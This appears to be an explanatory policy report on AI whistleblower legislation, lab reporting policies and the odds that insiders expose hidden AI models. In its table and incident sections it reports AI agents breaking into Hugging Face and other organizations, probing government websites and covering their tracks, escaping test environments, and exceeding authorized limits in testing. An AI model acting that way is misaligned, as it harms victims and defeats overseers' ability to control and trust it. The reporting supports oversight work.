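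In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the idea's best chance of a vote. They also wrote that the amendment added contractors, but S. 1792 already covered independent contractors when Grassley introduced it.

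Grassley then tried in late September to speed up S. 1792 by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500. This procedure skips a recorded vote, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains. The attempt evidently failed, since The Legal 500 reported on November 5 that the bill was still pending. The Legal 500 doesn't name an objector or give a reason.

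Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass by early January expires and must be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections, but three of the whistleblower bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority won't necessarily hurt its chances. As of December 1, lawmakers were still trying to add provisions to the defense bill, but the four proposals that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists all concern chip exports.

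### Proposals to strengthen the bill

Sayidali and colleagues support S. 1792 but want three changes. The first is a ban, like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, on agreements that discourage reporting. Under the current text, a lab couldn't use a nondisclosure agreement to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but it could still ask her to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The GAO found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when courts wouldn't enforce them, because employees don't know they're unenforceable. One penalty under the SEC's rule in fiscal 2024 was $18 million. A similar ban for AI would need an agency to look for these agreements, whereas S. 1792 relies on employees to complain after retaliation.

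Their next proposal concerns people whom labs don't pay. Outside researchers often test a model before its release through an unpaid partnership between the lab and their employer. If they notice that the lab has published only the flattering results and report it, the lab can cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a nonpublic system or related safety information. This limit seems sensible because it would cover invited testers without covering every customer who breaks a chatbot's terms of service.

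The remaining change, from Sayidali and colleagues, would add a sentence defining the cancellation of equity as retaliation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Suppose another lab fires an engineer earning $300,000 a year for making a report and cancels $2 million of her shares. After a year out of work, doubling her lost salary would give her $600,000, far less than the shares were worth. A court might award the value of the shares as compensation or consider it too speculative, especially if the lab is private.

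The longer list by Gitau and colleagues includes fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, which is up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. California's penalty is $10,000. The list also includes protection for employees whose visas depend on their employer, and for people who go public after other channels fail or when a serious danger is imminent.

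Another of their amendments would create a presumption that punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. A presumption would help employees in such cases, because they rarely have the documents that show why managers acted. It might also lead employees who expect to lose their jobs to file weak reports for protection.

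### Trade secrets, national security and costs

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* says lawmakers must balance useful disclosures against companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets, but argues that S. 1792 does this better than SB 53 while protecting more people. S. 1792 doesn't protect leaks to the public or to competitors. However, it has no rules for how officials should store a report or whom they may show it to, and it lets insiders approach any member of Congress. SB 53 at least exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Congress could add a similar exemption without reducing anyone's right to report.

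The same gap raises a national security concern. A report explaining how to steal a model's weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and a congressional office may not be able to protect it. Some labs also do classified work. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so an engineer who gave classified material to someone without clearance would probably have no protection. Banning sensitive reports would be worse for security, since it would silence people trying to warn the government about a lab's poor defenses. A secure office for receiving reports would address the concern more directly.

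The cost to ordinary businesses is harder to dismiss because the bill defines AI very broadly. The definition excludes common products such as word processors, but a hospital that uses software to read scans could face a claim. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, raised a similar worry in September 2026 when he blocked a separate bill that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software for analyzing prescriptions.

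S. 1792 wouldn't require the hospital to build, publish or audit anything. The hospital would face costs only if someone accused it of retaliation, though defending against even a baseless claim can be expensive. Congress could limit the bill to frontier developers and their contractors, but a threshold based on computing power would exclude a lab that concealed how much it had used.

### The FRONTIER Act and the fate of SB 53

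On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Sayidali and colleagues write that the draft also included whistleblower protections. Like S. 1792, it required only a reasonable belief, covered internal and external reports and barred forced arbitration. They consider S. 1792 the stronger proposal but find the same three gaps in both.

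Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft and put its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The bill would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organizations. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

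These duties would matter to whistleblowers because breaking them would violate federal law. If Congress passed both bills, a lab that concealed a reportable incident would commit an AI violation under S. 1792, and any employee or independent contractor who knew about it could report it. Section 1102.5 would also protect a California employee who reported it, because that section covers violations of federal law.

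Whether the fourth model would count depends on the bill's final text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models, as the fourth model does. Under such rules, hiding it could be illegal even if the lab never released it and nobody could show that it was dangerous.

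Federal legislation could also displace state law. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, with the override expiring after three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized," which suggests that federal rules would replace them. SB 53's requirements that developers publish a framework and summarize internal risks would be in jeopardy, and so might its anonymous reporting channel, which exists only for AI developers. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, but employees would have fewer state violations to report. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so more of SB 53 could remain.

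S. 1792 doesn't mention state law. An employee could presumably use it alongside SB 53, since an employer can obey two bans on retaliation at once.

Congress might pass S. 1792 as part of a deal to override state AI laws. Obernolte sponsors its House version and, as LawAI notes, was also the driving force behind an earlier attempt to block state AI regulation. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups supported the bill but opposed any such deal. They argued that overriding state laws would leave employees with fewer violations to report and less reason to expect enforcement. An overseer looking for hidden models would be worse off if S. 1792 replaced SB 53.

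### Paying for tips about smuggled chips

None of these bills would pay whistleblowers, but US Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would, through an award program at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, and the measure was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The act isn't among the chip bills that Lau and colleagues name as candidates for the defense bill.

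The program would copy the SEC's award formula, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version. Non-US citizens could qualify, which matters because the person who sees the chips change hands may be a warehouse worker in Singapore or Malaysia. The bill would also ban retaliation and create an online portal for tips. Penalties would fund the awards, and IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* predicts that the program will pay for itself.

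Such tips could help an overseer account for the world's AI chips, since a diverted shipment may end up in an undeclared data center. They would do little to expose an American lab that trains a secret model on chips it bought legally.

As at the SEC, whistleblowers would receive an award only if the government collected money. In November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Blacklisting a company may do more than a fine to stop the flow of chips, but it raises no money, so an insider whose tip led only to a blacklisting would receive nothing.

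## How has hidden activity at AI labs come to light so far?

In the best-known cases since 2024, insiders exposed restrictive contracts at AI labs rather than hidden models or training runs. The public learned about security incidents and unreleased models mainly from the labs and the press, and in one case from a victim. Insiders may have played a larger part than is publicly known, because officials keep tips confidential and reporters protect their sources.

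### What insiders revealed in 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the terms of the exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. The agreement barred departing employees from criticizing OpenAI for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. In a reply quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published leaked documents showing that OpenAI had used equity to pressure people who were leaving, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox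 show OpenAI pressured* (2024).

Kokotajlo said publicly, rather than in a secret tip, that he had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He also confirmed what he could lose by refusing to sign. OpenAI has since removed the policy, according to The Information.

Many people knew what the agreement contained because they had received it when they left, but it stayed secret until someone showed it to a reporter. Hundreds of people might also know about a hidden model, and the lab could keep them quiet in the same way if each stood to lose a large sum by speaking.

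A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous, according to Time. The signers warned that labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share what they know. They asked labs to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism by staff. They also asked labs not to punish people who go public after other channels fail.

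The letter didn't mention any specific hidden project or incident, and its effect is harder to trace than that of the Vox articles. LawAI quotes the letter's complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity. SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act both address this by protecting some people who report dangers that don't involve illegal activity, though lawmakers may have had the idea independently.

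In the third disclosure of 2024, one or more OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's nondisclosure agreements illegally discouraged reports to the authorities, which the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids. They followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair on July 1. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, whistleblowers gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press. The Washington Post was the first to report on it. The public might never have heard of the complaint otherwise.

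Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures, and he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. It was the first frontier lab to do so, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI labs. The complaint probably contributed to both events, but the Vox articles had already put OpenAI under pressure.

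### Disputed dismissals and public resignations

Labs also fire people for disclosing information, and outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has punished a careless leak or a justified warning. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It wasn't clear what OpenAI thought they had leaked when Silicon published *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

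In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies it, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. No published evidence settles the dispute. She objected to a product decision rather than a hidden project, so the case is more relevant to what may happen to employees who disagree with managers than to how hidden activity is detected.

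On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI accused them of giving confidential material to an outside AI safety organization, among other things. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Less than three weeks before the firings became public, he posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

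Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored. In an open letter, the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

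OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, but it did not say what the breach was, according to the full statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds the company's case weak because the researchers say they were each given a different reason in simultaneous meetings. He also cites a later Wall Street Journal report that the firings grew out of a leak investigation. That would fit OpenAI's account better than the idea that it simply wanted to remove critics, but it doesn't show that any of the three leaked anything improper.

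Whoever is right, the case matters to overseers because METR is not a government body, so SB 53 does not clearly protect a researcher who tells it more than her managers approved. OpenAI says it is finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors, and those contracts could state what staff may tell the assessors without permission.

Other insiders resigned and spoke out. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to put ads in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left warning that "the world is in peril," according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by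 promising a bill to pause AI development.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterward, had led the writing of its safety reports, so he was unusually well placed to know of any gap between the company's safety work and its public claims. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's essay at length. The essay is mainly about OpenAI's culture, which he considered too careless.

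These statements changed the public debate, but they consist mostly of judgments about risk and culture. A message naming an unlisted model and the cluster it runs on would help an inspector more.

AIWI has also reviewed six cases of publicly named whistleblowers in AI. According to AIWI, in every case the person tried an internal channel before going outside the company, and the company eventually made some kind of change. But six well-known cases can't establish a success rate.

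### Eight matters and how they became known

The table lists eight matters that labs did not make public at the time. Two concern contracts, two concern unreleased or internally used models, and four are security incidents.

| Matter | When it happened | When it became known | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Before May 2024 | May 2024 | Insiders and leaked documents, through the press |
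| OpenAI contracts that allegedly deterred reports to regulators | Before July 2024 | July 2024 | Insiders' tip to the SEC, then a letter that reached Congress and the press |
| Wide internal use of Anthropic's Mythos model | Late in the model's development | 2026 | Anthropic's own disclosure |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 16 for the break-in, later in July for OpenAI's role | The victim, then OpenAI |
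| Break-ins at three organizations by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Anthropic's own disclosure |
| Escapes from test environments at Google and Meta | 2026 | By early October 2026 | Company statements, but what prompted them is unclear |
| Access to government websites by OpenAI's agents | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI's own disclosure, then an outside security firm |
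| Safety problems with OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | September 28, 2026 | Press report |

The labs were the first to disclose three of the eight matters in the table, insiders two, and a victim and a newspaper one each. The first source for the Google and Meta matter is uncertain. Both matters known to have come from insiders concern contracts, and no technical matter in the table is publicly known to have come first from an insider.

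Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Tips and declarations both depend on somebody at the lab noticing what its systems are doing. If nobody at OpenAI knew before July 20 that its agents were involved, no employee could have sent a tip about the break-in, and an honest list of OpenAI's incidents would have left it out.

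OpenAI then let METR's staff, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood who was working for METR, study the incident at its offices for six days. METR published the results in late August. This is the clearest case here of outside researchers adding to public knowledge, but they needed OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI chose what they could see.

Anthropic announced its own incidents about a week after OpenAI's announcement. Some dated back to April, more than three months before the public heard of them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models involved was internal. An incident report can therefore alert an overseer to a model that customers have never used. The short gap suggests that OpenAI's news may have led Anthropic to check its records or to speak sooner, though the timing could be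 a coincidence.

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* lists Google and Meta among the companies that reported escapes in 2026, but doesn't specify whether they did so unprompted. This matters because a company that confirms a story a newspaper is about to print has disclosed the incident only in a narrow sense.

OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed government websites, and on October 1 the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that the agents had covered their tracks after getting in. That same week, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized access tied to its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), but that a notice did not necessarily mean anyone had seen confidential information. If many of these organizations first learned of the access from OpenAI, Hugging Face was unusually alert, and an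 overseer shouldn't expect other victims to report intrusions as quickly.

The story of GPT-6.1 Astra became public when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. Reuters, relaying the Journal's report, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. The Journal's source may well have been an insider. Its report on OpenAI's firing of three people accused of mishandling information cited people familiar with the matter.

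Like the surveys of detected fraud, the table leaves out activity that is still hidden, along with any tips that officials such as California's attorney general are quietly investigating. The SEC complaint is included only because its contents reached a senator and the press. The eight cases therefore can't be used to estimate what share of hidden activity insiders report, or to compare tips with audits as the fraud studies do. They do give some reason to doubt that insiders will reliably be the first to report an incident, since in several cases a victim or the lab reported it before any known whistleblower did.

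### What the labs' policies allow

OpenAI revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) in January, and AIWI considers it the most detailed policy of its kind that a frontier lab has published. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. They can report concerns to a manager, the legal or compliance team, or an anonymous hotline that lets investigators reply without learning the person's name.

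OpenAI handles reports of misconduct, meaning violations of law or company policy, differently from concerns about AI safety. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews witnesses. For some complaints, staff may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and tries to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It doesn't open a formal investigation, but it can refer the matter to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. Suppose an engineer reports that no overseer knows about a powerful internal model, but doesn't allege a violation. If senior executives knew all about the model and chose to keep it secret, compliance staff could conclude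 that the right people had decided and close the matter. The engineer would do better to report that the lab had left the model's risk assessment out of its summary to California, because that could be illegal.

OpenAI's staff may also go to outside authorities without telling the company first. Under the policy, these include the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, to whom people can report potentially catastrophic safety issues. This is a big change from the agreements of 2024. But the authorities described are all public bodies, so it's unclear whether private auditors and evaluators count. OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct, though an appendix for the European Union recognizes the limited cases in which EU law protects public disclosure. In a summary of the policy, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to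 reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

AIWI found that the revision fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. Among other gaps, the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for its internal channel, or describe a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. But it does open the anonymous hotline to everyone, not only the safety staff whom SB 53 covers. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court unless a law or contract backs it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes an earlier complaint that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, whose job is to defend the company. The compliance team now coordinates reports, but AIWI says it is unclear how independent that team is from the legal team and executives.

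Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks from its models. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, staff have an anonymous channel for such violations, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The published policy may not cover an employee's report that Anthropic has concealed a model without breaking its framework.

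In January 2026 AIWI wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. AIWI had been campaigning for labs to publish them, and The Information reported that one lab, which it didn't name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, graded the labs' whistleblowing policies in November 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic released their latest ones. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2, xAI 1.0 and the Chinese labs 0.5 or less. Several labs scored 10 on some criteria. Google had the highest average despite scoring only 2 for how easily people could access its policy. Some of the evidence came from the companies. Anthropic, for example, had no public policy at the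 time and described its protections in a survey response, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

### Do employees know and trust these channels?

There is little evidence beyond anecdotes about how lab employees view internal reporting systems. *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal for published policies, draws on interviews with current and former lab employees but doesn't give a sample size. Many interviewees didn't know, understand or trust their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked, and others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. The interviews show that some lab employees have these doubts, but not how common the doubts are, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower organization.

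The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies rather than their staff. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes questions about who receives reports and whether former employees and contractors have weaker protection. A lab can answer these accurately even if few of its engineers could name a reporting channel.

AIWI is surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which reporting channels they know about. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. In June 2026, AIWI was still recruiting participants and had not announced a sample size or results.

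The survey will have trouble getting answers from the most cautious employees. All questions are optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI tries to exclude impostors by asking about details that only lab staff would know. It promises not to collect metadata (technical records of how someone used the survey), but says on the same page that it monitors metadata to detect false responses. AIWI may mean only that it records timing and navigation without identifying anyone, but the apparent contradiction could still deter an engineer who knows about a secret project from responding.

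## How likely is an insider at a secretive lab to report?

Nobody has directly measured how likely an insider at a secretive lab is to report. The chance that a lab's hidden project gets reported depends mainly on how many people know enough to report it and how likely each of them is to do so. If 200 people know about the project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. Past secrets suggest that 1 percent may be too high for a closely guarded project, and a lab that wants to hide something can reduce both the number of people who know and the chance that each of them reports.

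### Why the number of witnesses matters

Suppose that n people know about a project and that each has a probability q of reporting it within a year. Each person then stays silent with probability 1 − q. If they all decide independently, the probability that everyone stays silent is (1 − q)^n, so the probability P that at least one person reports is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With 20 people and a q of 1 percent, the chance that nobody reports is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so P is about 18 percent. The table gives P for other values.

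| Chance that each person reports in a year | 5 people know | 20 people know | 200 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

More time has the same effect as more people. Twenty people who know a secret for five years have as many chances to report it as 100 people do in one year, and P is about 63 percent in both cases.

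Only people who know enough to report count toward n. For the unlisted fourth model, n might be just five, the people who drafted the lab's list. With a q of 1 percent, those five give the overseer a 5 percent chance of a tip each year. If the lab had to show employees what it had declared, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and 300 of them noticed the omission, the chance would rise to 95 percent. The original five would each need a 45 percent chance of reporting to match that, which no reward or legal protection seems likely to produce.

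### What moves people to report, and what stops them

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, and typically spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each. They compared several accounts of each case before deciding what had motivated the person, because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as altruistic.

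Moral motives were far more common than financial ones, though only four of the whistleblowers had reported through a process that could have paid them. At least ten also seemed to have a grudge.

The most common forms of retaliation were harassment and dismissal, and at least four whistleblowers received death threats. At least 43 percent of the group had feared retaliation before they reported, and social pressure affected at least 47 percent.

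To estimate q from these cases, an overseer would also need to know how many colleagues had the same information and kept quiet. Beri and Baker gathered what they could about such colleagues but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish. A colleague who kept quiet may have had equally strong moral objections but greater financial obligations.

Just 13 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample had sought anonymity, but the share among all whistleblowers is probably higher, because the sample includes only famous cases. Almost three quarters of the cases are American, and the median organization had about 38,000 employees, probably several times as many as an AI lab that isn't part of a large technology company. Intelligence was the most common industry, with a fifth of the cases. That is more encouraging for overseers of secretive labs, because it shows that people sometimes speak up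 even in organizations that are very good at keeping secrets. But leaks from spy agencies also make unusually good news stories, so they are more likely to end up in a sample of famous cases.

Lawsuits under the False Claims Act provide better evidence on how much reporting harms whistleblowers. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers through court records, background checks and a professional networking site. Only 21 percent of the employees' allegations had led to no retaliation, close to what Dyck and colleagues found at large companies. More than a third had led to dismissal. The companies opened an internal investigation in just 6 percent of cases.

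The later effects were milder than the famous cases suggest. On average, whistleblowers found a new job in about a year, and 52 percent of those jobs were at least as good as the old one. But that result covers only 89 people with profiles on the networking site, and someone whose career had collapsed might not keep a profile. Whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower than those of similar colleagues one, five and ten years later, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Most of the loss fell on rank-and-file employees. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses.

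An engineer at an AI lab could lose much more. The economists collected data on the median income of the whistleblower's neighborhood, a measure that would barely change if the engineer lost $2 million in shares but stayed in the same house.

People do seem more likely to report when they have less to lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not all baseless. The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This is good evidence that q depends on what a person expects to lose. But unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of an AI engineer's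 pay, and none of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI.

Some employees stay silent for other reasons. According to *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), employees often don't know that a regulator has a whistleblower program, or doubt that it will investigate. An office can address both problems more cheaply than it can match a lab's salaries.

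### When everyone has the same reason to stay silent

The formula for P assumes that each employee decides independently whether to report. Colleagues at a lab share an employer, a financial interest in the stock price and often a set of beliefs, so the same reason may keep all of them quiet.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that conditions at a lab silence everyone this year. Perhaps the company is about to sell shares to the public and each employee stands to make a fortune, or perhaps everyone believes that managers read all messages. In the other 40 percent of cases, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1 percent (40 percent of 2.5 percent), but the chance of at least one report is now:

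P = 0.4 × (1 − 0.975^n)

With 20 people, P is 16 percent, only slightly below the earlier 18 percent. With 200 people, it falls from 87 to 40 percent. It can't go above 40 percent however many people know, because extra witnesses make no difference when the same pressure silences all of them. Waiting may not help either. If the pressure comes from shares that nobody can sell for three years, employees who stayed silent in the first year will probably stay silent in the second.

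People in a large group may also be less likely to report because each expects somebody else to do it. If q fell from 1 percent to 0.2 percent as a group grew from 20 people to 200, P would rise only from 18 to 33 percent.

Shared circumstances can also make people more willing to speak. A public dispute or a frightening incident may sway many people in the same week, and the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter probably found it easier to sign together. An overseer therefore benefits from witnesses whose interests differ from those of the lab's staff. Ten technicians who work for a cloud provider and own no shares in the lab could be more useful than another hundred of the lab's own engineers.

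### Estimates from secrets that came out

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate q from history. He wanted to show that hoaxes involving hundreds of thousands of people, such as a faked moon landing, would quickly fall apart. He used three real secrets that insiders had exposed:

- The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as people who might have exposed it.
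- The Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. It lasted 25 years after penicillin became a known cure, and Grimes counted 6,700 people.
- Unsound forensic work at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed after about six years, with 500 people counted.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then worked backward to the yearly chance per person. The first two cases gave about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gave 245 in a million, or roughly 0.02 percent. The highest rate is about a fortieth of the 1 percent used above. If 200 people at a lab knew about a hidden model, the chance of exposure each year would be under 0.1 percent at the lowest rate and about 5 percent at the highest. Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that 125 people could keep a secret for a century with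 a 5 percent risk of exposure.

These estimates are probably too low, because Grimes was arguing that large conspiracies fail and deliberately chose assumptions that favored the conspirators. He acknowledged that far fewer than 30,000 people would have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, the estimate rises a hundredfold, to 0.04 percent. In the FBI case, counting only the 28 specialists in hair analysis raises the estimate to about 0.4 percent, although Whitehurst's complaints covered more than hair.

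*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes the same objection about numbers and adds one with the opposite effect on the estimate. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and including those that never did, which nobody can count, would reduce the estimate. Hagen also doubts that three such different cases belong in one calculation. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, while Snowden had to plan carefully and take enormous personal risks.

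Readers of the journal also found a mathematical error. As nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, Grimes's formula fails when the number of conspirators changes over time. In some of his curves, the chance that a secret has already come out falls over time, which is impossible. The journal's editor agreed but noted that the main conclusions used a constant number of people, for which the formula works. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, restates the model in a form that allows for changing numbers. The lack of data is a more serious problem than the error, since three cases whose results differ by a factor of 60 can't establish a general value for q.

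With the smaller headcounts, q falls between 0.04 and 0.4 percent. A secret known to 200 people then has an 8 to 58 percent chance of coming out each year, and one known to 20 people has a 1 to 8 percent chance. These ranges are very rough, but they make the 87 percent figure look optimistic.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's observation that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. They worked for the institution, came across the problem and objected. In Beri and Baker's sample, too, at most a third of the whistleblowers were complicit. The most likely source of a tip about a hidden model may therefore be someone on the edge of the project, such as an engineer who wonders why a cluster is busy, rather than a member of the team that built the model.

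### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union hid a much larger project than any of Grimes's three. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, it created Biopreparat, which developed them while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine business. By common estimates, about 30,000 people worked at Biopreparat alone and about 60,000 across the whole program.

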